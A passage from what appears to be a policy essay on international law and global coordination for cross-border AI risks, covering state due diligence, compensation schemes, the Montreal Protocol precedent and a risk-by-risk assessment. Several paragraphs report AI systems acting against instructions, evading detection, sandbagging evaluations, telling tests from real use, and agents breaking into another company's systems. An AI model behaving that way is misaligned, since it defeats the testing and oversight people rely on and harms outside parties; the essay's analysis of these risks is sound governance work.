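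Open-weight models closely fit this example. Publishing a model does not itself injure anyone, and a criminal's later use of it resembles the later use of the weapons. The attack on the hospital is harder to classify. Patients could suffer physically, but the agents would only have sent data, and it is debatable whether sending data counts as an activity with a physical quality.

| Case | Foreseeable? | Significant? | Physical consequences? |
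|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system mismanages a chemical plant near a border | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company's agents shut down a hospital abroad | Yes, at least since July 2026 | Yes | Disputed |
| Criminals abroad use a published model to make a weapon | Depends on what tests showed | Yes | Probably excluded as later misuse |
| A chatbot covertly promotes one side in a foreign election | Yes | Depends on the effect | No |
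| An AI service takes the work of foreign translators | Yes | Possibly | No |

Coco and Dias argue that the physical limit applies to the articles but not to the customary duty behind them. They cite official surveys that include legal claims or rules covering lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of evacuating people. On their reading, a state could breach its duty by letting people on its territory use AI to steal private data or spread disinformation abroad.

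Their evidence is suggestive but thin. Anxiety about radiation and the cost of relocation follow from a physical danger, and the lost revenue came from drawing a boundary. They also quote the first head of the Commission's project, who denied that he had meant to confine the project to ecology, but he was still discussing physical uses of territory. A 1936 treaty they mention, which requires its parties to prevent broadcasts that incite war, is a better example because it shows that states can agree to control harmful information. Sceptics could answer that states needed a treaty because the general duty did not already cover such information.

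Costa Rica also reads the duty of due diligence broadly. Its 2023 statement on international law in cyberspace applied the duty to harm done through computer networks. The country had suffered such harm in 2022, when criminals disabled its tax and customs systems with ransomware and the president declared a national emergency. Other states disagree about how far the duty extends. Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence as an obligation in their use of information technology. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific due diligence rule for cyberspace.

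France might therefore do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, which is not limited to physical effects, provided it could show that the attack violated its rights and that American officials should have known about it. Claims for purely economic losses are the weakest. In its 1931 report on the Trail smelter, a joint American and Canadian commission recommended payment for damaged property, but not for the lost trade of local businesses or the lost income of professionals. Portuguese translators who lost customers to an American AI service would be in much the same position.

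### When a government runs the system

So far the dangerous system has belonged to a private company. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, was testing an American company's model when the model took harmful action against a real software project outside the test. The institute said no harm resulted.

When a company runs a test, its government is responsible only for its own failure to supervise. But a government body's actions count as the state's own, even if its staff exceed their instructions. Britain therefore could not claim that it didn't know about or control a test run by one of its own government bodies.

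International law does not yet settle whether the model's actions also count as the institute's conduct. If the model is a tool, like a drone, Britain itself has acted against the software project, and its careful preparation may be no defence if the act violated another state's rights. If only the decision to run the test and the staff's supervision of it count as conduct, Britain can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. The second view seems fairer when a model does something its operators neither wanted nor expected. But it would also let a government disguise a deliberate attack by claiming that the model acted against its instructions, so a court would need to see the institute's records.

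The company that built the model was under the authority of its home state, the United States, but British officials decided how to test the model. The United States' responsibility would depend on whether the company had passed on what it knew about the model's behaviour, and whether American rules should have required it to do so.

Coco and Dias advise states to ensure that an AI system is sufficiently predictable before they deploy it, and to avoid machine learning if they cannot explain its decisions. Taken literally, this advice would stop a public institute from testing any leading model, although such tests help governments learn what the models might do. A more workable standard would allow tests of unpredictable models but require stronger isolation and closer monitoring.

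### Borrowing compensation schemes

Under the duty of prevention, a state that took reasonable care owes victims nothing, and domestic law may not compensate them either. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers. Tran examines whether compensation schemes from other fields could be used for AI, and finds an obstacle in each.

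Nuclear conventions make the operator of a reactor liable without fault and direct nearly all claims to it, a rule lawyers call channelling. Victims therefore need not work out who was to blame. The courts of the country where the accident happened usually hear the claims. Under the revised Paris Convention, the operator's insurance must provide at least €700 million, the operator's state another €500 million, and the member states together a further €300 million. Compensation for the worst accidents can far exceed this total of €1.5 billion. For the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, which is outside the convention, it has exceeded ¥10 trillion, tens of times as much.

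Tran's main doubt is that AI has no equivalent of the reactor operator. A clinic in Vietnam might use a chatbot that a local start-up built on an American model. A fault in that model could bankrupt the start-up if the law channelled every claim to it. The American developer has more money but may have no control over how others alter its model. States would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which is harder than detecting a radiation leak. The revised Paris Convention generally gives victims ten years to claim for damaged property and thirty for injuries, but some harms from AI may build up slowly with no clear starting date.

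Even the liability rules for nuclear reactors raise problems of fairness. During the drafting of the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that channelling liability to operators would let negligent suppliers escape it. Cautious countries may also resent paying for accidents in countries with more reactors or worse safety. Tran expects similar disputes over AI because a few countries develop most of the leading systems.

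During the Covid-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects from vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove negligence, and the programmes covered conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Tran thinks this approach suits AI in one respect, because victims often cannot show what went wrong inside a system. The objection is that governments had a reason to support vaccines that protected the public, whereas companies develop AI largely for profit. If taxpayers covered the losses while companies kept the profits, companies would have less reason to be careful.

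Tran makes an exception when governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. The exception would probably cover a government that tests a dangerous model. Tran also suggests that slow government action may matter less after an AI incident than in a pandemic. This is plausible for a faulty chatbot but hard to reconcile with Tran's warning about catastrophes that no single state could manage.

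Private insurance could handle many smaller losses. Insurers pool the premiums of many customers, pass some of the risk to reinsurers, and can sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Tran notes that this works best when losses are foreseeable and limited, and that many countries have weak insurance markets. AI makes insurance harder because thousands of products may depend on the same model. An insurer can cope if a few of 10,000 customers have accidents each year, but one fault in a shared model might make them all claim at once. A company's liability would also still be limited by what it owns, however large the insurance pool.

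### No common rule in advance

A state that has suffered harm also needs somewhere to bring its claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. After Chernobyl, no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union, although several considered it.

Even a willing court judges one state's conduct at a time, usually after the damage has occurred. The Trail tribunal gave its final decision more than nine years after the period for which Canada had already agreed to pay. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. A ruling against the United States might influence other governments, but it would not bind China or specify how either country should test its next model.

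Suppose one government requires six months of safety tests before a company may publish a powerful model, and another requires two weeks. Each can argue that its rule is reasonable. Due diligence does not specify how long tests must last, which dangerous capabilities require a company to stop, or who could decide between the two governments. The Commission expects national laws to incorporate accepted international standards and uses those standards to judge whether a state has done enough. States have not agreed on standards for most tests of advanced AI, so a court has little to measure their conduct against.

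Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that, given technology leaders' own warnings about AI, international legal efforts to regulate it are urgently needed. Such warnings already bear on the existing duty, because they make it harder for a government to claim it could not have foreseen the danger. But the government must still decide which precautions to require, with no assurance from the warnings that other governments will require the same.

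## When a cross-border risk requires coordination

If governments cannot count on one another to take the same precautions, they can negotiate an agreement to do so. Such agreements take years to negotiate, cost money to run and limit what each country may do, so the fact that a risk crosses a border is not enough to justify one. The Australian mayor's complaint about ChatGPT, for example, crossed a border, but a single court could have dealt with it.

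### Three arguments for global governance

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. As AI becomes more powerful, it creates risks and ethical problems all over the world, from biased decisions and lost jobs to military uses and environmental damage.
2. We have a moral responsibility to deal with these problems and to make AI benefit humanity as a whole.
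3. The effects of AI cross borders, so national regulation is not enough.
4. We can therefore fully meet our responsibility only through global cooperation and global governance.

Global governance need not mean a world government here. Coeckelbergh includes councils, international agreements and specialized agencies.

Some people also call for international coordination because they fear a race between countries to develop AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common ruler would live in constant fear of one another, so they have good reason to accept a sovereign who keeps the peace. The Hobbesian argument about AI applies this reasoning to countries. Without an authority above them, countries compete to develop the technology and neglect safety and ethics, and most of them end up worse off.

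Hobbes thought rulers lived in a state of nature with one another, but he did not propose a world government. He thought their subjects could still work and prosper behind defended borders. Countries are also less equal than people. Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by trickery or with help, whereas Luxembourg poses no such threat to China. The comparison between countries and people becomes stronger if a technology gives small countries the power to do enormous harm.

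Coeckelbergh thinks the case for global governance does not need this argument. The EU, the United States and China had already begun to regulate AI, so a world without a global authority might be less bleak than the Hobbesians expect. He also sets aside a third argument, that AI at least as capable as people could threaten human survival. Scientists disagree about this danger, and he worries that such warnings add to the power of executives like OpenAI's Sam Altman, who create the problem and then claim to sell the solution. He thinks someone who rejects both arguments should still accept the moral one, because national rules protect only the people lucky enough to live under them.

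The moral argument alone does not show why governments need to coordinate. A race would explain why governments acting separately fail even when each sees the danger. Without a race, it is unclear why Kenya, for example, could not pass its own law to protect Kenyans from a biased lending program. If Kenya lacks inspectors, France could pay to train some, and neither country would need a global framework.

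In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), Coeckelbergh gives the Hobbesian argument a larger role. He fears moral appeals will fail in the current political climate, but suggests governments might still accept a few common rules out of self-interest. He would combine the two arguments, which is an improvement because the moral argument explains why a government should care about foreigners and the Hobbesian one why governments that care may still fail.

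### The missing premises

The conclusion that states must act together does not follow from the fact that a risk crosses borders. It also requires that:

1. the harm would be serious;
2. the people exposed to it cannot protect themselves at an acceptable cost;
3. states acting separately will not prevent it;
4. states acting together would do better;
5. the costs and dangers of acting together are smaller than the benefits.

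Coeckelbergh mixes harms with unequal benefits, and the two call for different responses. Suppose a hospital in France uses AI to detect cancers early and a hospital in Chad cannot afford to. Patients in Chad are no worse off than before. France may have a duty to share the system, but it can do that alone.

Whether people can protect themselves depends on the hazard and on their wealth. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records may recover from a cyberattack in days instead of months. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, keeps copies of essential government data on servers in Luxembourg. Even this defence took some coordination, because Estonia needed Luxembourg to agree to give the servers legal protection like an embassy's.

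Some defences require giving up too much. A country could avoid most foreign cyberattacks by disconnecting itself from the internet, but few of its people would accept losing access. Even a defence with few drawbacks can be unfair, because it makes the potential victims responsible for protecting themselves from a danger that somebody else created.

### What states can do separately

In *Living in and coping with world risk society*, Beck (2011) assumes that no nation can cope with its problems alone. He likens a state that acts alone to a drunk who looks for his lost wallet under a street lamp because the light is better there. But Britain brought its own epidemic of mad cow disease, one of Beck's examples, under control mainly by banning infected feed and slaughtering cattle.

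The rules of one large market can sometimes change products worldwide without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European Union's influence of this kind the "Brussels effect". Companies have to follow EU rules to sell there, and following them everywhere is often cheaper than making two versions of a product. After the EU passed a law requiring a common charging port for phones, Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide in 2023.

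When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones, however, the company at first did so only in the EU. Software is easy to vary from country to country, so the Brussels effect is weaker for AI than for phone sockets. It also does not stop a foreign laboratory from running dangerous tests on models it does not release. Coeckelbergh could add that Kenyans have no vote on European rules. That is a good reason to dislike the Brussels effect, but the effect could still prevent harm.

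Separate rules can even be better than common ones, because countries learn from each other's mistakes. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The drug was already on sale in West Germany and Britain, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, kept asking for more evidence. By the time doctors discovered in 1961 that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, it had harmed thousands of babies, few of them American. If a single world regulator had approved the drug, it would have harmed far more babies.

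A country can learn from another's mistake without being harmed by it if the hazard stays where governments permit it. Thalidomide, for example, did most of its damage in countries that allowed its sale. But a virus that escapes from a laboratory can infect people in countries that would never have licensed the laboratory.

### Whether acting together would do better

An international agreement can also fail or cause harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a risk causes $10 billion of harm a year when states act separately. A common institution would prevent $6 billion of that harm if it worked, but it has only a 50% chance of working, so its expected benefit is $3 billion a year. It costs $1 billion a year to run. Each year there is also a 5% chance that an industry or a powerful government will capture it for its own purposes and do $20 billion of damage, which adds $1 billion of expected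 harm. The institution's net expected benefit is therefore $1 billion a year. If the chance of capture were 10%, it would only break even, and at 15% the world would be better off without it.

Nobody has such figures for AI, but countries have plenty of experience with international institutions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on it to weigh the arguments for and against a central body. Creating one can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expect talks on AI to be difficult because a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments do.

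Negotiators also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which negotiators weakened so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since withdrawn from the agreement twice.

Coeckelbergh answers critics who say states should not give up power by repeating that we have a moral responsibility to act. But someone can accept that responsibility and still doubt that a global body is the best way to meet it. Coeckelbergh answers critics who say states will refuse by pointing to international rules for aviation and nuclear technology and to the UN's work on climate change. These precedents show that agreement is possible, though he leaves out attempts that failed. The UN's climate panel reports on the science but cannot limit anyone's emissions. He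 also acknowledges doubts about the nuclear comparison, including that nuclear weapons may be easier to control because they need specific materials.

Coeckelbergh answers the objection that global governance is undemocratic by arguing that it need not copy the nation state and could be more democratic than today's UN. That is true, but we have to weigh the benefits of coordination against the dangers of the body that governments would probably create, and many of those governments are not democratic. Coeckelbergh concedes that the UN's advisory body on AI had a rather selective membership, and that how to organize global governance needs much more research.

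Powerful interests can capture international governance whether or not it has a central body. A single institution gives lobbyists one place to go, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic as an example. But if the work is spread over many institutions, only rich countries and companies can afford to send experts to all of them.

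A tyrannical world authority would be worse than a tyrannical national government because people could not flee to another country, as they sometimes can now. Beck sums up the world's choice as "either Kant or catastrophe!", but Immanuel Kant feared that a world state would become a soulless despotism, and in 1795 he recommended a federation of free states instead. The danger depends on what an international agency has the power to do. It is tiny if the agency collects figures on chemical production, but serious if it is allowed to search any computer in the world.

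Coeckelbergh also responds to companies that fear regulation will hurt innovation. He argues that clear rules make business more predictable, and technology companies have themselves asked for regulation. But a large company may support rules because its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them, so its support is weak evidence that the rules would help innovation.

### Different values

Countries may also disagree about what counts as a good rule. In 2024 Coeckelbergh argued that international human rights institutions have had some success despite such differences, and that ethical guidelines for AI look surprisingly similar around the world. A year later he was more cautious, writing that Europeans may stress individual privacy where East Asian societies stress collective harmony. Even governments that sign the same principle can write opposite laws. Critics cited by Coeckelbergh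 note that people have appealed to human dignity both to defend and to oppose robots that care for the elderly.

His suggestion that states agree on a few minimal rules out of self-interest is a better answer. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about most political questions in 1963 but still stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Shared values matter more when the rules are themselves about values, as rules on political speech by chatbots would be.

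### How much coordination

Under the principle of subsidiarity, the lowest level of authority that can do a job should do it. The idea comes from Catholic social thought, and the EU wrote it into its treaties in 1992. Where the EU and its members share a power, the EU may act only if the members cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU could achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the proposed action. These conditions are close to the premises that separate action fails and that joint action would do better.

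Under the principle of subsidiarity, anyone who wants to move a decision to a higher level must justify the move. The principle doesn't specify who should judge whether the lower level has failed, and a government accused of neglecting a danger will usually say it has the danger under control.

The same preference for the least that will work applies to the form of coordination, which ranges from exchanging facts to using force.

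| What states do together | Example | What each state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Share information | Warning others of a nuclear accident | Some secrecy |
| Assess evidence | The UN's climate panel | Very little |
| Set common standards | Safety standards for airliners | Some freedom to design its own rules |
| Accept binding limits and enforce them at home | The Montreal Protocol | The right to exceed the limits |
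| Admit inspectors | Checks on civilian nuclear material | Some privacy on its own territory |
| Enforce rules jointly | UN sanctions on North Korea | Some control over its own trade |

An early warning about Chernobyl would have helped Sweden, but information is not enough if the threatened state cannot act on it. Strict limits are of little use if nobody can detect violations, so states may have to accept inspectors before they can rely on each other's promises.

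Stricter rules do not always require a more powerful central body. Cihon and colleagues point out that centralization is a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization oversees most trade rules, while environmental rules are spread across hundreds of separate agreements, some of which impose firm obligations.

### Acting early or waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to act. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. International negotiations make the problem worse, because they give the technology several more years to become established.

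Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct. A government can license a new chemical for five years instead of indefinitely, or avoid depending on one supplier. Treaties can have the same flexibility through expiry dates and regular renegotiation, which Cihon and colleagues suggest for AI. But this advice is of limited help with irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of an AI model.

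The precautionary principle is a response to the same uncertainty. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Rio version is modest, since it rules out only one reason for delay. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

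The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because precautions carry risks too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed several nuclear power stations early and burned more coal and gas in their place. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. A government that requires proof that reactors are safe should require the same proof for coal and gas plants, and neither could meet that requirement.

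Beck expects politicians to be too cautious, because failing to act hurts them more politically than overreacting does. This is plausible once the public is frightened. Before then, warnings are easy to ignore, and a politician who spends money on an obscure danger may get no credit for preventing it.

A better rule is to compare the harm of acting too early with the harm of acting too late. If early action would do little harm and could be undone, while waiting might cause permanent damage, a government should act on weaker evidence. If a ban would deprive patients of a medicine and the suspected harm is mild, the government should wait for stronger evidence. States that agree on the evidence can still disagree about how bad each mistake would be, particularly if one country would lose an industry and another might lose its coastline.

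### The ozone layer

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to make refrigerators safer. In the 1920s, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people if they leaked. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found a substitute that was neither poisonous nor flammable. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by breathing some in and blowing out a candle. Manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

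As Beck observes, nobody in 1930 could have suspected what chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would do to the atmosphere. A strict precautionary rule at that time would have left people with kitchen refrigerators that used the poisonous gases CFCs replaced.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were too stable to break down near the ground and would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. A chlorine atom isn't used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and losing it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

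Some countries acted on their own. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community, home to several large producers, adopted weaker limits. World production fell for a while, but other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s production was rising again.

In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The damage was far worse than forecast (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*). On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. At first, it only required industrialized countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of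 the century and freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two weeks before scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had said in 1986 that it could produce substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Both facts support Pielke (2012), who disputes the usual account that scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments made a treaty, and industry then invented substitutes.

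The Montreal Protocol's arrangements for changing its limits mattered more than the modest first limits. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains that members must review the controls at least every four years, with advice from expert panels, and report their data annually. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs in industrialized countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They allowed exceptions for a few essential uses, including asthma inhalers. Adjustable limits were a practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma because governments could start before they knew how far they would need to go.

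Members of the Montreal Protocol also stopped trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* describes how this ended the competitive advantage of staying out. Few developing countries joined at the start. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to help with their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, including $360 million in new money.

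Every state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue.

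A single year's ozone hole is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong polar winds created more of the cold conditions in which ozone breaks down. A scientist quoted by NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, estimates that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

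### What went wrong with the remedy

Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues blame this partly on the lack of a central authority over environmental treaties, which allowed the ozone treaty to encourage the use of gases that worsened climate change, the problem another treaty was meant to solve. The ozone treaty's members agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that these cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100.

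The negotiators also exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. They assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical leakage at 3.6% and projects that it could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this industrial use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024.

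There has also been cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had unexpectedly risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities took action. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed Antarctic recovery by well over a decade. Monitoring still has gaps, especially in the global South, and in November 2026 members failed to agree on new stations.

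### Why ozone was an easy case

The ozone problem met all five premises. The harm was serious, and people could not protect themselves well enough. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the American interior secretary, favoured hats, sunglasses and sunscreen over a treaty. Hodel said they had misrepresented him. Critics of the idea pointed out that it would not protect fish or crops.

The spray-can bans had shown the limits of separate action. Before the Montreal Protocol took effect, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion. The country would gain about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, and about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in. Coordination was therefore expected to bring much larger benefits, and the dangers of a small secretariat, a fund and some trade restrictions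 were slight by comparison.

By these figures, the largest economy would have gained many times its costs even if every other country had done nothing, so it had little reason to free ride and a strong reason to press others to join. This was unusual, because in most cross-border problems a state's own share of the benefit is too small to justify the cost.

The CFC treaty also had a narrow task. In an oral history from ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, an American negotiator says the first talks covered only eight chemicals. A handful of large companies made most of them and could expect to profit from the substitutes. Refrigerators kept working, so customers barely noticed the change. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, and scientists in other countries can measure them there without anyone's permission. The Stimson Center looks to the treaty for lessons about cyberspace,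 but no comparable remote measurement can detect a hostile program lying dormant on a private server.

CFCs also offered little military or political advantage, so the United States and the Soviet Union could both give them up without fearing that the other would use a secret stock to get ahead.

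## Which risks from advanced AI need coordination

The same AI model could help a terrorist design a virus and help a bank decide who gets a loan. Governments may have to work together to stop the terrorist, but the bank's own government can usually deal with an unfair loan. Because AI risks differ in this way, the table assesses six of them separately, using four of the questions that determine whether a cross-border risk needs coordination.

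| Risk | Does the harm cross borders? | Can one country defend itself? | Do national incentives fall short? | Would coordination help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Yes, because infections spread | Only partly, since vaccines take months | Yes, because most victims may be foreigners | Yes, if few suppliers and developers stay outside |
| Cyber misuse | Yes, through networks and shared software | Partly, with backups and quick repairs | Partly, because governments also exploit flaws | Yes for warnings; **disputed** for limits on states |
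| Loss of control over AI | Yes, if the system can act online | **Disputed**: it depends on how capable the system is | Yes, if governments fear falling behind | **Disputed**: safety tests may miss the danger |
| Racing between states | Yes, by making other AI risks worse | No, because rivals may not slow down too | **Disputed**: some governments think winning is safer | **Disputed**: rivals may be unable to check compliance |
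| Job loss | Yes, through trade | Mostly, with taxes, benefits and training | Mostly not, because the unemployed can vote | A little, mainly on taxing profits |
| Biased or faulty decisions | Sometimes, if the service is foreign | Mostly, by testing or refusing the service | Mostly not | A little, unless many countries rely on one model |

### Biological misuse

Biological weapons are the clearest case for coordination. A contagious virus released anywhere could reach most of the world before anyone had a vaccine. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not show that the models would have helped. A company can hardly settle the question by asking novices to make a weapon, and even asking a model to do part of the work can be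 dangerous.

An attacker needs only one unsafe AI model and one careless supplier. Suppose ten companies sell custom-made DNA, and nine of them check whether customers are ordering parts of a dangerous virus. An attacker who knows this will go to the tenth, so the checks at nine companies may remove much less than 90% of the risk.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a UN Security Council meeting that countries should start with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A 1972 convention already forbids biological weapons, so such a ban would be easy to sign but might add little. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. An agreement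 requiring AI developers to test their models and DNA suppliers to check their orders would probably do more, because it would cover companies that might accidentally help an attacker.

Open-weight models need precautions before release, since nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers removed dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learned it and was harder to retrain for harm. If developers in only one country did this, an attacker could download a model built without this precaution in another country.

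### Cyber misuse

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, which protected the organizations that had installed it. The attackers used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret for its own operations. Somebody had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. Everyone's computers would have been safer if the agency had told Microsoft sooner, but the agency would have lost a way to spy.

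AI can help both attackers and defenders find such flaws faster. At the Security Council meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another about vulnerabilities. Even rivals could benefit from these warnings, though governments would probably keep quiet about flaws they wanted to exploit.

States find it harder to agree on and enforce limits on their own conduct. In 2015 UN members endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over an attack that cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainians in December 2015.

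Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the same meeting that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wants wider use of open-source AI. He has a commercial interest in this because his company hosts open models, but the company also had to use one to analyse the July break-in when commercial models would not do it. Attackers can use open models too, and defenders benefit most if they can repair flaws quickly. A small hospital with no security staff may gain little from a model that lists the weaknesses in its systems.

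### Loss of control

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries could not contain the risks of the most advanced AI. He named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as three major threats. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Bengio said some leading companies' systems had already acted against instructions and tried to evade detection.

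Bengio is right about most countries, which have no authority over the leading laboratories. But the United States could greatly reduce the danger from American laboratories without a treaty. It needs other countries' cooperation mainly to deal with laboratories elsewhere and to be confident that they will not take advantage of its caution.

The urgency of the problem depends partly on whether AI will soon automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. If the gap persists, governments have more time to prepare for the most extreme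 scenarios. But control can fail well before AI does original research, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing any scientific discovery.

Shared safety tests would help only if they worked. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that in experiments some performed worse on purpose when researchers evaluated them. If the United States and China accepted each other's test results and the tests missed the same danger, both would be falsely reassured.

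Reports of actual incidents avoid part of this problem because they describe what a system did outside testing. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all asked the Security Council for better incident reporting, though they disagree about much else. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their AI agents did. Amodei wanted a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security.

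Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. If companies had to report every unexpected message between agents, officials might overlook the important ones. But a rule covering only actual damage would have let companies keep quiet about the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

Few governments are ready to collect such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

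### Racing between states

A race to develop advanced AI gives governments a reason to accept the other risks, though it does no harm by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that three more months of testing would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% but give a rival a 30% chance of taking the lead. Because the chance of being overtaken is thirty times the reduction in the chance of a disaster, a government will skip the testing if it thinks being overtaken is more than one-thirtieth as bad as a disaster. If both governments delay together, both are safer and neither falls behind.

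President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence", his name for AI, "wins" (Sinha, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, 2026). The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the world could not afford a "race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). The two men disagree about what losing would mean. If an unfriendly government with a decisive lead in AI would be as dangerous as an accident, slowing down is unwise without reliable proof that the rival has slowed too.

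That proof is hard to get. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London institute Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. A deal without such checks would rest on trust, which the two governments lack.

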